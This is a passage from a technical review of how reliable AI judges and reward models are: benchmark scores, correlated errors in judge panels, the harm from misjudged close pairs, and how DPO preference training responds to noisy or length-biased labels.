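| GPT-5.4 | 1 | Yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | No | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | Yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | Yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | Yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | No | 71.4% | 0.4 |

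Eight scores cost only five times as much as one, because the provider charges for the prompt once. The first three scores provide about 70% of the gain. Using a smaller model eight times can therefore be better than using a larger one once.

Lail and Markham's scoring rule exaggerates the benefit of averaging because it counts a tie for the highest score as wrong. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of prompts with one score per response, but on only 4.5% with eight. If every tie were between the right response and one wrong response, breaking ties at random would raise accuracy to about 82% with one score and 84% with eight. Some ties probably involved more responses or excluded the right one, so the real gain is likely between two points and the reported 9.8.

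Sampling can also leave a judge's accuracy almost unchanged on its weakest subjects. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles and critiques before scoring. It repeats this several times and votes on the result, with help from a second reward model. In the PPE scores listed by Whitehouse and colleagues, using 32 samples raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 70.4% on pairs that test instruction following, but only from 50.1% to 50.8% on coding, which is still close to chance.

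### Do the benchmarks still separate the best judges?

JudgeBench clearly separated the models available in early 2025. The best was o3-mini at 80.9%, followed by o1-preview at 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 73.1%. By 2026, He and colleagues had reported 87.4% for an open model on a larger set of pairs.

Judges may not be able to score much higher than that. If all the labels that Land and Bikel flagged are wrong, and wrong labels are just as common in the pairs they didn't check, a perfect judge would score about 91%. The margin of error on 350 pairs is about 3.5 points at this level. JudgeBench can still tell a strong judge from a weak one, but it probably can't rank frontier models reliably.

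On RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties section, the best score rose from 84.7% in 2025 to 86.8% in 2026, when Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash written guidance. Haiku scored 85.8% with every prompt weighted equally, but it averages 84.0% if each section counts equally, as in the other two scores.

Some strong models now have nearly the same overall score. With eight scores and the extra criterion, GPT-5.4 reached 83.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 83.4%. The models differ more on precise instruction following, where GPT-5.4 scored 48.8%, Sonnet 59.6% and Haiku 68.1%.

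Newer models also get similar scores when they judge pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. All three scored between 91% and 93%, a difference too small to rank them with so few pairs.

### Voting and shared errors

A majority vote is more accurate than any single judge if each judge is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent. The table shows this for judges that are right 60% of the time overall. In the middle column, every pair is equally hard. In the last column, each judge is right 80% of the time on half the pairs but only 40% of the time on the other half, where a persuasive error misleads most judges.

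| Number of judges | Right 60% of the time on every pair | Right 80% on half the pairs and 40% on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 9 | 73% | 62% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% |

Voting selects the more common verdict, so on pairs that most judges get wrong, adding judges makes the panel more likely to be wrong. If every judge makes the same error, more votes can't correct it. Asking one judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict has the same limit.

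Researchers measure shared errors by recording which items each judge gets wrong and calculating the correlation between those records. They can convert the average correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

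Using models from different companies didn't help much. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When all nine judges agreed, the panel still differed from the human majority on 9.1% of items, although some of those items may have more than one reasonable answer. When the judges were split, the panel differed from the human majority on 36.9% of items, so a split vote can help identify pairs to send to people.

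Kohli also tested the panel on the original RewardBench. The correlation was 0.44, and the panel scored 92.7%, below its best member's 95.5%. An evaluator would need some trusted labels to identify that member.

Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it was 0.56. At a correlation of 0.56, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs are both wrong on about 4.8%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

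Wrong labels could account for much of this correlation, because accurate judges will all appear to make the same mistake when a label is wrong. Suppose 4% of labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs. The judges would match the labels about 92% of the time, as these three do, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues reversed random labels and found little change, but they tested only the ten open judges, which make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter.

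The effective number of judges is also a poor guide to a panel's accuracy. The three frontier models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right on 93.3% of the RewardBench 2 pairs, while its members averaged about 92%. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but scored 91.5%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, the mixed panel did best with 71.3%. The three frontier models scored 68.0% by majority vote, below their individual average of 71%, which can happen when most judges are wrong on the same pairs.

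Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether their ten open judges significantly favored one side. In up to 28% of these tests, the result was significant only if every vote was counted as independent.

Another way to combine models is to have them debate. ChatEval, which does this, scored 34.0% on JudgeBench, well below GPT-4o's 50.9% with a plain prompt. This is only one debate system, so others might do better.

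### Near-ties and matters of taste

Longer reasoning can uncover a subtle error, but in a near-tie it may only produce more arguments for an arbitrary choice.

PPE's separate scores for human votes and correctness offer a useful comparison. Whitehouse and colleagues report these results:

| Judge | Human votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| The same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.1% | 71.1% |
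| J1-70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a reward model that writes no reasoning | 68.3% | 66.7% |

Training Llama to reason made it much better at identifying correct answers but barely changed how often it agreed with people. DeepSeek's reward model agreed with human votes as often as DeepSeek-R1 did, a far larger model that reasons at length, but was almost ten points worse at identifying correct answers. Training on suitable preference data may matter more than reasoning for predicting people's preferences.

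Inconsistent human votes limit how high any judge can score, but that limit must be at least 68.3%, so it doesn't fully explain J1-70B's small gain. Reasoning helped the smaller J1 judge more, raising its agreement with human votes from 56.4% to 60.3%. Its starting model scored not far above chance, so it probably missed some differences that were clear to people.

Repeated sampling improved judges' agreement with human votes. DeepSeek-GRM's rose from 64.7% to 67.2% with 32 samples, and J1-70B's from 66.3% to 67.0%. Sampling can reduce random variation in a judge's verdicts on questions of both taste and correctness.

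Brief explanations from AI judges have had mixed effects on their agreement with people. Wang and colleagues found that explanations made little consistent difference for GPT-4o on MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous. In Kohli's main test, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the panel's agreement with the human majority from 72.0% to 69.2% and raised the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

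None of these tests is limited to near-ties, since the human votes also cover pairs with a clear winner. A more direct test would run one judge at several effort levels on near-ties that many people have rated.

Averaging can also express a slight preference, which is an advantage on near-ties. If people split 55 to 45, a slight preference describes their opinion better than a clear winner does. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with the average human vote on all MT-Bench pairs, including those that divided people. Using the model's average scores instead of its most probable ones reduced the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097.

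## When does a wrong verdict on a close pair do harm?

Even the best judges and panels make mistakes on close pairs. The harm depends on how much worse the chosen response is and on whether the verdict is used to rank models, pick a response or train a model.

Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs matter much less for ranking than agreement rates suggest. They use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two texts' strength scores determines how often the stronger text should win. At a gap of 0.1, it should win 52.5% of the time, so a loss is hardly surprising. At a gap of 4, it should win 98.2% of the time, so a loss is strong evidence against the true ranking. Reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by the size of the gap. A reversal at a gap of 4 therefore counts 40 times as much as one at a gap of 0.1, whereas an agreement rate counts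 both equally.

### Judges with the same agreement rate

Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with simulated human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. The more of a judge's disagreements were on far pairs, the less closely its ranking matched the true one, even though it agreed with the human verdicts on more of the close pairs.

The effect was larger when the simulated humans always chose the stronger text. It was smaller when agreement was higher, because every judge then ranked the texts almost correctly. It was also smaller when judges picked at random on close pairs instead of disagreeing with people.

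Six small language models then compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders. A pair counted as close if the gap between the two texts' human ratings was in the smallest quarter of all gaps, and as far if it was in the largest quarter.

On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano had similar order consistency overall (80% and 78%), but mini's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.83, compared with 0.69 for nano. Mini was more consistent than nano on far pairs (96% against 90%) and less consistent on close ones (66% against 72%). Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% of close pairs and 46% of far ones, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, almost the same as nano's.

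The table shows how well order consistency tracked ranking accuracy. The last column contains the published correlations, and the other two are calculated from each judge's published scores.

| Order consistency on | School texts (6 judges) | Student essays (6 judges) | Both (12 data points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far pairs | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Close pairs | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.25 |

Far-pair consistency was a good guide on both datasets, while close-pair consistency was a good guide on the essays but useless on the school texts. The pooled figure of 0.25 therefore makes the contrast between far and close pairs look more general than it is. Each dataset had only six judges, so all of these correlations are imprecise.

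A further check suggests that verdicts on near-ties add little to a ranking. About 28% of the essay pairs had equal human scores, and dropping them brought every judge's ranking closer to the human one. Part of that gain may come from using the human scores to decide which pairs to drop.

Brocai and Becker warn that results from educational texts may not apply to question answering or model leaderboards. They also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and when evaluators compare leading models of similar quality.

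### The expected loss from a verdict

The gap can also measure how much quality is lost when a judge picks the worse response:

expected loss = gap × chance of choosing the worse response

If the judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, this equals gap / (1 + e^gap). The last row of the table is an invented example of a pair with a subtle error, where the gap is large but hard to see, contrary to the model's assumption.

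| Gap | Chance of choosing the worse response | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 |
| 1.3 | 21.4% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 4, with a subtle error | 45% | 1.80 |

At a gap of 0.1, even a judge that was always wrong would lose only 0.1 per pair. The expected loss peaks at a gap of about 1.3, where the judge is right almost four times in five, then falls at wider gaps because errors become rare.

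The subtle-error pair has an expected loss of 1.8, about 25 times that of an ordinary pair with the same gap. If the verdicts split 55 to 45, a Bradley-Terry model would give a gap of only 0.2 and an expected loss of 0.09, which would hide the larger loss. The argument that mistakes on close pairs do little harm therefore applies only to near-ties.

### Ranking many models

In a long ranking, most pairs are far apart. Among 100 evenly spaced models, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that with even spacing, the chance of a weaker model beating a stronger one under the Bradley-Terry model falls exponentially with the number of places between them. A judge can therefore make many random errors between neighbours and still get the overall order roughly right.

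Even with many comparisons, the order of the leading models may be fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most influenced the Chatbot Arena rankings. Removing just 2 of 57,477 human votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, above another version. In those two votes, the version that moved up had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. This fits the Bradley-Terry argument, because an upset across a wide gap has a large effect on the estimated strengths. Removing two votes at random would be very unlikely to change the leader.

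Ordinary comparisons with a much stronger or weaker model give little information about which of two close models is better. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks that compare every model with a single reference model. When the reference was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, it beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others ranked.

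Telling close models apart also takes many more verdicts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 23 informative comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better if it wins 75% of them, but 617 if it wins 55%.

More verdicts help only if the judge's errors are random. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 52% of contests, but B writes longer responses and the judge's preference for length reduces A's share to 48%. Further verdicts would only make the wrong order look more certain. The simulated judges never consistently favoured a particular text, so the simulation doesn't test this. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about position, length and other biases, and proposes estimating these biases together with the models' strengths.

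*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a ranking depends on the choice of judge. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and scored one another's answers. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, which came last in the combined ranking, tied for first when it judged itself.

When a single randomly chosen judge did all the scoring, the top model differed from the five-judge panel's choice in 51% of repeated trials. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of judge calls. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model leaves the ranking unchanged, so the harm comes from leniency that varies between models. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

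*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine models, excluding contests that humans called ties.

| Judge | Agreement with individual votes (kappa) | Order consistency | Correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 83.0% | 0.89 |
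| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 87.6% | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 89.4% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 78.5% | 0.17 |

These results partly support Brocai and Becker. Flash-Lite and Haiku often disagreed with individual voters but ranked the models almost as people did. The two most consistent judges ranked them less accurately. But among these five judges, those that agreed more with individual votes also tended to rank the models better, so pairwise agreement was informative here. Han and Kim note, though, that closer agreement with voters doesn't make a judge's verdicts more correct.

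For 23 pairs of models, people preferred one model in at least 60% of contests. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced that preference reliably on 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts per pair. On eight pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus failed to reproduce the human preference reliably on eight pairs and Luna on 16. Their estimated win rates were either too close to 50% or on the wrong side of it. Developer bias may have contributed, as Opus favoured other Anthropic models and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic models too.

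### Choosing one response

When a judge picks responses for users, a correct choice for one user doesn't make up for a mistake for another, so the expected loss applies directly to each choice. Judging a thousand near-ties with a gap of 0.1 would lose about 47.5 units of quality in total, as would judging about 26 of the invented subtle-error pairs.

GPT-5 scored 21% on Landesberg's recovery measure when choosing among four responses. The measure gives more weight to larger gaps between responses, so if the reference scores are sound, this result cannot be dismissed as harmless disagreement over near-ties. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can still be suitable for comparing models across many prompts.

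The share of choices that change is less informative about harm. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that reordering a judge's scoring rubric changed the top-ranked response on 21% to 38% of prompts, even for the judge with the least position bias. Such a change would do users little harm if the old and new winners were almost equally good, but it could give them a wrong answer if the new winner contained a subtle error.

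### Training on the verdicts

Many small errors can add up in training if they favor the same kind of response. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 near-ties in which one response is longer. If it chooses at random, the number of wins for longer and shorter responses will usually differ by no more than about 200. If it chooses the longer response 60% of the time, longer responses will win 2,000 more comparisons than shorter ones. Each label has almost no effect on quality, but together they encourage the model to write longer responses.

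A judge that is wrong on 45% of subtle-error pairs picks the right response in most of them. But it may still miss particular kinds of error most of the time, and training on its labels would reward the model for making those errors.

Some errors do little harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. These methods generally make a response more likely if its reward is above the model's average for that prompt, and the effect is larger for responses the model already produces often. An error therefore has little effect if the judge misranks two responses that both score below average, or misjudges a response the model almost never writes. An error is more dangerous if the judge gives an above-average score to a fluent wrong answer that the model often produces.

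An error can even help when a model often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives an excellent one. Training may make the mediocre response dominant before the model learns the better one, and scoring the mediocre response too low can prevent this. Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified model, then trained four small language models with 13 reward models. Ranking accuracy usually predicted the training gains better when they ignored errors that were probably harmless, but its correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4.

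Accuracy is also less useful for predicting training results because it ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model, which always picks the best of several responses, can train a model more slowly than a less accurate one if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the model being trained is likely to write.

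Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels and treated each in turn as the true standard. The accuracy of the other models correlated with their results at 0.75 when they were used to select responses and 0.61 when they were used to train a model with PPO.

The most informative test pairs also differed between selection and training. For selection, they contained a middling response and a poor one. For training, they contained a good response and a middling one, probably because training moves the model towards better responses, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

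## Why are so many pairs close late in preference training?

Preference training often runs in rounds, each starting from the model that the previous round improved. One round of a typical loop has four steps:

1. The current model writes several responses to each of a few thousand prompts.
2. People, an AI judge or a reward model rank the responses.
3. Developers pair a high-ranked response with a low-ranked one and train the model to prefer the first, often with DPO.
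4. The new model writes the responses for the next round, usually to new prompts.

Both responses come from the model being trained, so the pair is called on-policy. They share the model's knowledge, habits and style, so they tend to be more alike than responses from two different models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a version called self-rewarding, in which the model also acts as the judge in step 2. If the model's writing improves but its judging doesn't, its feedback stops improving. A later variant, meta-rewarding, therefore also trains the model's judging.

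### How the easy comparisons disappear

If a model ignores part of the request in 30% of its responses to a prompt, two random responses will differ in this way 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), and most judges will see which is better. Once training has reduced the fault to 2% of responses, only about 4% of pairs will differ in this way. Most of the remaining pairs differ in ways that matter less or are harder to see, such as the choice of examples or a small error.

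Two responses can also be close because both are bad. A model that fails a hard problem 95% of the time produces one right and one wrong answer in only about 10% of pairs. If training lowers the failure rate to 50%, that share rises to half. It can therefore rise before it falls, and harder prompts can raise it again. Meta made its prompts more complex as its model improved, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

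DPO has its own difficulty with responses that are alike. Its update for one pair is:

update = β × (1 − σ(m)) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, and ∇ log π is the change to the model that would raise that probability fastest. β is a constant, σ is the logistic function, and m measures how far training has already moved the two probabilities apart. At the start of a round m is usually 0, so every pair has the same weight of one half, regardless of its quality gap.

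If the two responses are nearly identical, the same changes would make either one more likely, and the terms in the last bracket almost cancel. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also concludes that DPO can learn little from such pairs. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The constant can differ between pairs and rounds, so the proof doesn't show how quickly the updates shrink in practice.

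The terms cancel when the responses are similar in content. Two equally good answers with little in common still produce a sizeable update toward whichever one is labeled as preferred.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the judge cannot resolve gaps smaller than 1. The difference between two random responses has a standard deviation of s√2, so:

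share of pairs the judge cannot resolve = 2Φ(1 / (s√2)) − 1

The formula gives 28% when s is 2 and 84% when s is 0.5. It does not include average quality, so a model could improve greatly without its pairs becoming closer, as long as its responses to each prompt still varied as much in quality.

Developers can widen the gap by sampling more responses and pairing the best with the worst. The table shows the effect, assuming the ranking is perfect but the judge still has to compare the two to confirm it.

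| Responses per prompt | Average gap between best and worst (s = 0.5) | Cannot resolve, s = 2 | Cannot resolve, s = 0.5 | Cannot resolve, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 28% | 84% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 1.16 | Under 1% | 38% | 96% |
| 8 | 1.42 | Under 1% | 15% | 91% |
| 16 | 1.77 | Under 1% | 1% | 75% |

The gap between the best and worst of eight sampled responses is about two and a half times as wide as the gap in a random pair. That is enough to separate most pairs at s = 0.5 but few at s = 0.25, so a model whose responses keep converging will need larger and larger samples.

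A real judge's scores contain errors, so it doesn't always pick out the best and worst responses. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true gap between the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses averages 5.5 at s = 2, compared with 5.7 without errors. At s = 0.5, it averages only 1.0, compared with 1.4. Even if all eight responses were equally good, their highest and lowest scores would differ by 1.4 on average. A wide gap in scores is therefore weak evidence of a real difference when the same scores were used to choose the pair.

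*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for the normal distribution. The researchers approximated the rewards of 400 responses to each of two prompts with normal curves, although they note that rewards are often skewed or clustered. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs with different reward gaps. When the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the prompt's average, the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 34.6% if the rejected response scored one standard deviation above average, and 48.2% if it scored two below.

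But the widest gap did not always work best. Xiao and colleagues tested four models, pairing the highest-scored response with the lowest from 5 to 200 samples per prompt. Results did not improve steadily as the number of samples grew.

### Evidence that pairs become closer

*Llama 2* describes more than a million human comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches, drawing responses from better versions of its chat model as they became available. The share of pairs that annotators rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to the improving models. But over the same period it also asked annotators for harder prompts, collected longer conversations and brought in new annotators, and any of these could have affected the ratings. The description gives no percentages, so it is better evidence that close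 pairs became more common than that most pairs were close.

This trend is a problem for reward models. In the same ratings, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator less often as pairs got closer: on 79.1% of pairs rated "significantly better", 66.9% of those rated "better", 59.8% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.5% of those in the closest group.

Wang and colleagues made the most direct measurement of this narrowing in a self-rewarding loop. They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scored responses, then had GPT-4o-mini rescore the pairs from every round. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's responses.

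The ninefold fall may overstate how much variety the model lost. The scoring scale stops at 5, so the gap would narrow as more responses approached the top. The gap would also shrink if the model became worse at picking out its own best and worst responses. But neither explanation easily accounts for the growing similarity, so the responses probably did converge to some extent. The model continued to improve, with its AlpacaEval win rate rising from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth.

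*AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of responses from a single model, Mistral-7B, with pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models. The paper also used Mistral-7B to calculate how probable each response was.

| Source of the pair | Similarity of chosen and rejected | Log probability per token, chosen | Log probability per token, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
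| UltraFeedback | 0.64 | −1.140 | −1.927 |
| Mistral-7B itself | 0.86 | −0.268 | −0.271 |

The log probabilities correspond to typical token probabilities of about 32% for UltraFeedback's chosen responses and 15% for its rejected ones. In pairs of Mistral's own responses, the figure is about 76% for both, so Mistral was almost equally likely to write either one.

This comparison shows that on-policy pairs are more alike, but not that they become more alike over time, because Shen and colleagues measured them only once. Responses that are similar in meaning may also differ in quality. Shen and colleagues say that such pairs are harder for a reward model to rank, but they didn't test this. In their experiments, training on a model's own responses gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.7%, compared with 20.8% for training on UltraFeedback's responses. The same reward model ranked both sets.

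Other work assumes that the pairs are close. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that self-rewarding forces a model to choose between responses of similar quality, and that the resulting errors accumulate over the rounds. It illustrates this with one pair in which people rated both responses highly, but doesn't count how many pairs are like it.

A pair can also be close for the model being trained even when the judge labeling it sees a clear difference. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from a Llama-3-8B model after one round of DPO. They measured the margin between two responses by how much more that training had raised the probability of one than the other. A separate reward model chose the response with the larger increase in only 54% to 55% of small-margin pairs, compared with 61% to 63% of large-margin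 pairs.

Yet the small-margin pairs taught the model more when the separate reward model supplied the labels. This may not conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that small gaps trained a model poorly, because they measured the gap with the reward model that labelled the pairs, while Yang and colleagues measured it with the model being trained. A pair is most useful when the judge can detect a difference that the model hasn't learned. Such pairs become scarce late in training if the judge is no better than the model.

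### Judged pairs in recent recipes

Published recipes differ in how they use judged pairs. For Llama 3, Meta trained directly on human-labelled pairs with DPO, using the latest batches and discarding pairs with similar responses. Meta later used judged pairs less directly for a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of this model. Annotators compare responses for how engaging they are, and these pairs train a reward model. The chat model goes through a small DPO stage, mainly for urgent safety and style fixes, followed by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

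For that last stage, Nie and colleagues first used an online form of DPO, which still trains on pairs. They later switched to a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which learns from the scores of all the sampled responses to a prompt. In a test with users, the switch led to a 1.52% increase in their measure of how many people engaged.

Their reward models also give some evidence that pairs were not becoming closer. On new batches of pairs from existing conversations, a reward model trained only on older batches scored between 56% and 62%. After training on each new batch, the reward models scored between 72% and 74% on it, with no decline from September to December 2024. The lower scores were therefore probably due more to the new pairs being unfamiliar than to their being close. However, growing amounts of training data could have hidden the pairs becoming somewhat closer,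 and many of the pairs were not strictly on-policy, because some responses came from other models or from instructions to rewrite a response.

Close responses are also a problem when training uses scores instead of pairs. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99 therefore have the same effect on training as scores of 9, 5 and 1. If the small differences are only noise, the model learns from that noise. Nie and colleagues make this less likely by favouring prompts whose responses vary widely in score.

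For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an answer key or a set of tests, which can separate a right answer from a nearly identical wrong one. These automatic checks also provide less information as the model improves, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, every answer is correct in 66% of groups of eight. Such a group leaves the model unchanged, whereas a judge forced to choose between two close responses may label the worse one as better.

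Nie and colleagues point out that conversation has no such objective check, which helps explain why human comparisons remain central to their recipe. An assistant trained mainly for mathematics and programming could use far fewer human comparisons. Two recipes from one company are too few to estimate how the industry divides late training between judged pairs and checkable rewards.

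## What does a model learn from unreliable labels on close pairs?

DPO trains a model directly on preference labels, so its formula shows what a wrong label does.

### How DPO uses a label

DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy from the start of the round, called the reference model. For each pair, it calculates a margin:

m = β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

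Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The margin is positive if training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives 0.03 to 0.1 as common values. Training then reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(m)

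The logistic function σ turns the margin into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and approaches zero as m grows. Its slope gives the update from the previous section:

update = β × (1 − σ(m)) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected))

The last bracket gives the direction of the update, and the weight, 1 − σ(m), shrinks as the model learns the pair. The weight starts at 1/2 for every pair, because the model and its copy are then identical, and falls to 0.1 when m reaches 2.2. With β at 0.1, this means the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If each response is 200 tokens long, this requires the probability of each token to change by only 5% to 6%.

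The DPO formula doesn't measure the quality gap between two responses. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO treats all pairs equally, although some preferences are much stronger than others.

Later in training, a wrong label can receive more weight than a correct one. Suppose a model has learned from other pairs to favour accurate answers, so that m is 2.2 for a new pair with a correct label, which gives a weight of 0.1. Reversing the label changes m to −2.2 and raises the weight to 0.9. Houliston and colleagues conclude that DPO is particularly sensitive to wrong labels.

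When similar pairs recur, however, the correct labels can limit the effect of the wrong ones. If 10% of labels are wrong, the margin settles at 2.2, where nine correct pairs with a weight of 0.1 each offset one wrong pair with a weight of 0.9. For a label noise rate e, the margin settles at log((1 − e)/e), which is only 0.2 when e is 45%. Random errors weaken the model's preference for the better response but don't eliminate it.

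A model can also memorise individual pairs, including those with wrong labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that a second pass through the same data lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy on new pairs from 71.2% to 68.4%. They did not test whether wrong labels caused the drop.

Training on pairs that differ by only a few words can also backfire when the labels are correct. Houliston and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO made both responses less likely while raising the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one.

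### Random errors

At the start of training, reversing a label reverses the update exactly, because the weight is 1/2 either way and only the sign of the bracket changes. If a correct label produces an update u, labels with a noise rate e produce on average:

average update = (1 − e)u − eu = (1 − 2e)u

| Label noise rate | Share of the signal that remains | Pairs needed for the same certainty |
|---|---|---|
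| 0% | 100% | 1× |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8× |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3× |
| 40% | 20% | 25× |
| 45% | 10% | 100× |
| 50% | 0% | No number is enough |

The number of pairs needed grows quickly as the signal weakens, because the random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. If the signal is one tenth as strong, the variation must also be one tenth as large, which takes about 100 times as many pairs. This assumes that updates from different prompts already vary so much that wrong labels add little to the variation.

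A mixed dataset can lose much of its signal in this way. Suppose 80% of pairs are close, and the judge mislabels 45% of them but only 5% of the clear ones. If correctly labeled pairs of both kinds would push the model equally far in the same direction, the dataset keeps 26% of the signal it would have with correct labels, and more than two thirds of that comes from the clear pairs. Training on the clear pairs alone would use a fifth of the data and make the signal about 1.5 times as strong relative to random variation. But the clear pairs can't teach the model to avoid a kind of subtle error that appears only in the close pairs.

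### Errors that follow a pattern

More data helps only when the errors are unrelated to what the responses contain. The judge from an earlier section chooses the longer of two near-tied responses 60% of the time, so a model trained on its labels gets more updates towards longer responses than towards shorter ones. Adding pairs makes the overall shift towards longer responses more consistent.

DPO can amplify the bias. Suppose a model could write only one long and one short response, and the labels favored the long one 60% of the time. The margin between them would settle at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds of the long response would grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began by writing each half the time would end up writing the long one 98% of the time. Training normally stops well before this point, so the real effect should be smaller.

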